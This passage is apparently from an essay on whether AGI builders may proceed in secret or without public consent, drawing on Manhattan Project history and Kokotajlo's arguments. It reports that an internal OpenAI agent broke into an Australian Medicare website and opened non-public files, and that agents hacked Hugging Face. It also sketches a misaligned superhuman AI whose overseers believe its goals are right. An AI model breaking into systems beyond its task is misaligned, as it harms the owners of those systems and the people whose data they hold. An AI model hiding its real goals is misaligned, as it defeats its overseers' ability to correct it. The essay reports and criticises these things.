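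Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. After doing calculations and arguing for a while, they concluded that it was safe. They were right, but they could rely on well-tested laws of physics. Nobody has laws that predict what goals an AI will acquire in training, so Kokotajlo expects similar arguments about AGI to involve more speculation and fewer calculations.

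Secrecy also made it harder for the project's scientists to act on their doubts. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might make an immensely powerful bomb, and at first vowed to tell nobody. Once war broke out he feared that Germany was building one, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project, as Bostrom and colleagues relate. He later joined the Manhattan Project and left after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat, but he could not tell the public why. In July 1945 about 70 of the project's scientists petitioned Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan a public chance to surrender, but he seems never to have seen the petition.

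Kokotajlo thinks an AGI project would be secret by default. In 2025 he guessed that a new ability typically existed for three to nine months before a company announced it. He expected that gap to grow with AGI, because leaders would fear a backlash and because using AI to do the research would leave fewer people who might talk. He argues that the leaders would probably tell the president, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

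If the builders go ahead without asking, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the AI was safe. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI with the wrong goals whose overseers believe it has the right ones. If these people did get the goals right, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else. They might hold on to it for fear of being put on trial for the risks they had taken.

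Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. This argument is less convincing for competition within America, since one company probably cannot spy on another as well as a government can.

He wants companies to reveal what their newest systems can do, publish their reasons for thinking the public is safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. He doesn't want them to publish the models themselves, which terrorists could use. He accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into checking the builders' reasoning, though these figures are guesses. His proposal is still a good answer to the 2011 author, who treated secrecy as a choice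 between telling everyone everything and keeping quiet.

### Eighty-three days

Although a company can no longer hide that it is trying to build such systems, it can hide what the systems have done. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a government website with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament.

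| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw in its website |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Australians learn of it |

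OpenAI told the government 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its own staff had recorded it. It said it had spent the time after its staff recorded the breach "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The earlier delay was probably honest, since OpenAI found the breach only by searching the records of billions of runs. That is hardly reassuring, because the company did not know for almost two months what its own agent had done. The government was also slow, taking a day and a half to read the message, which OpenAI had sent to an address meant for security tip-offs.

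OpenAI disclosed faster in July, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, it realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* dates OpenAI's disclosure to late July, so OpenAI took at most 11 days. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July, and other people were likely to ask who had done it. The Australian government hadn't noticed its own breach. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a company may plausibly disclose faster when somebody else might find out. If an AGI project were secret, nobody outside it would know there was anything to ask about.

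The delay annoyed Australian politicians at least as much as the breach did. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay "way too long" and complained to Altman, who admitted problems with OpenAI's protocols. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the breach also brought closer scrutiny of new data centres and of whether AI companies had a "social licence", meaning public acceptance of their business.

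On 10 November Albanese accepted 18 recommendations from a government review, including to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time and an offence of failing to prevent an AI from doing harm. The government also plans a regulator that can fine companies. It did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). In October, OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they decide for themselves whether to report such breaches and would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

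OpenAI has survived the exposure so far. Australian police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* predicts that OpenAI will escape any penalty. But although Albanese considered the hack itself minor, it led to plans for a new regulator and possibly a new criminal offence. If there were still time to act, a company caught hiding a self-improving AGI could expect a much harsher response.

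### Announcing it and carrying on

Building AGI openly without approval is better than building it in secret. People who know about a project can protest, refuse to work on it or elect politicians who will stop it, and outside experts can look for mistakes. A builder can also see that its rivals have held back and ask whether it has misjudged the risk.

However, announcing a project is not the same as asking for permission. Kokotajlo admits that under his proposals the same small group would still decide. Even if all 10,000 outside researchers called a system unsafe, the company could go ahead. Openness also helps the public only if the news comes early enough. If a company announced its plans six months before training, there would be time for a referendum as quick as Austria's, but announcing a finished AGI would be too late.

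A company might reply that businesses in a free country don't need permission for whatever the law allows. That is a good defence of opening a restaurant, but a poor one for a project that may kill people outside the company, and it no longer applies once voters or legislators have refused permission.

People who practise civil disobedience openly break a law they think is unjust, and they usually accept the punishment and try to persuade the majority to change its mind. Builders who carried on after the public refused might compare themselves to these people, but they would be imposing the risk on the majority without waiting for it to agree.

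### Thanked by the survivors

The builders may hope that people will be glad afterwards, but such approval can't show that the risk was worth taking, because people would give it only if the gamble had succeeded. If AGI cured most diseases, billions of people might well say that they would have agreed had anyone asked. Now imagine ten identical worlds that each take a 10% risk of extinction. On average, people in nine of them will survive to thank their builders, and everyone in the tenth will be dead. Survivors would be just as thankful if the risk had been 50%.

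Approval after the fact also depends on who is asked and when. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans thought the bombing was justified, compared with 14% of Japanese. These polls concern the use of the bomb, not the decision to build it, but they show that early approval in one country is weak evidence of lasting or wider approval.

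The law sometimes lets people approve a decision after someone has made it for them without permission. If an agent buys a house on a client's behalf without authority, the client can accept the purchase later, which generally makes it as binding as if she had authorised it. But she must know the important facts and be free to refuse the house. If a superintelligence already ran much of the economy, people asked to approve it might not be free to refuse. They might also get most of their facts from the superintelligence, which would probably be even more persuasive than the chatbots that beat champion debaters.

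If the results are good, a grateful public might forgive the builders, just as a patient's relatives might forgive a surgeon who operated without consent and saved the patient's life. Forgiveness still assumes that the builders did something wrong. People who judge acts only by their consequences may deny that, but most of them would judge the gamble by the odds beforehand, not by how it turned out. If those odds justified going ahead, the builders could have put that case to the public.

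Treating a good outcome as permission would also encourage builders to take the risk again. If seven projects in a row each carried an independent 10% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all of them would be about 48%.

A company could make later approval more meaningful by keeping its AGI under control until the public had voted on whether to shut it down. But that would be close to a vote on release, held after people had already faced the danger of training and testing.
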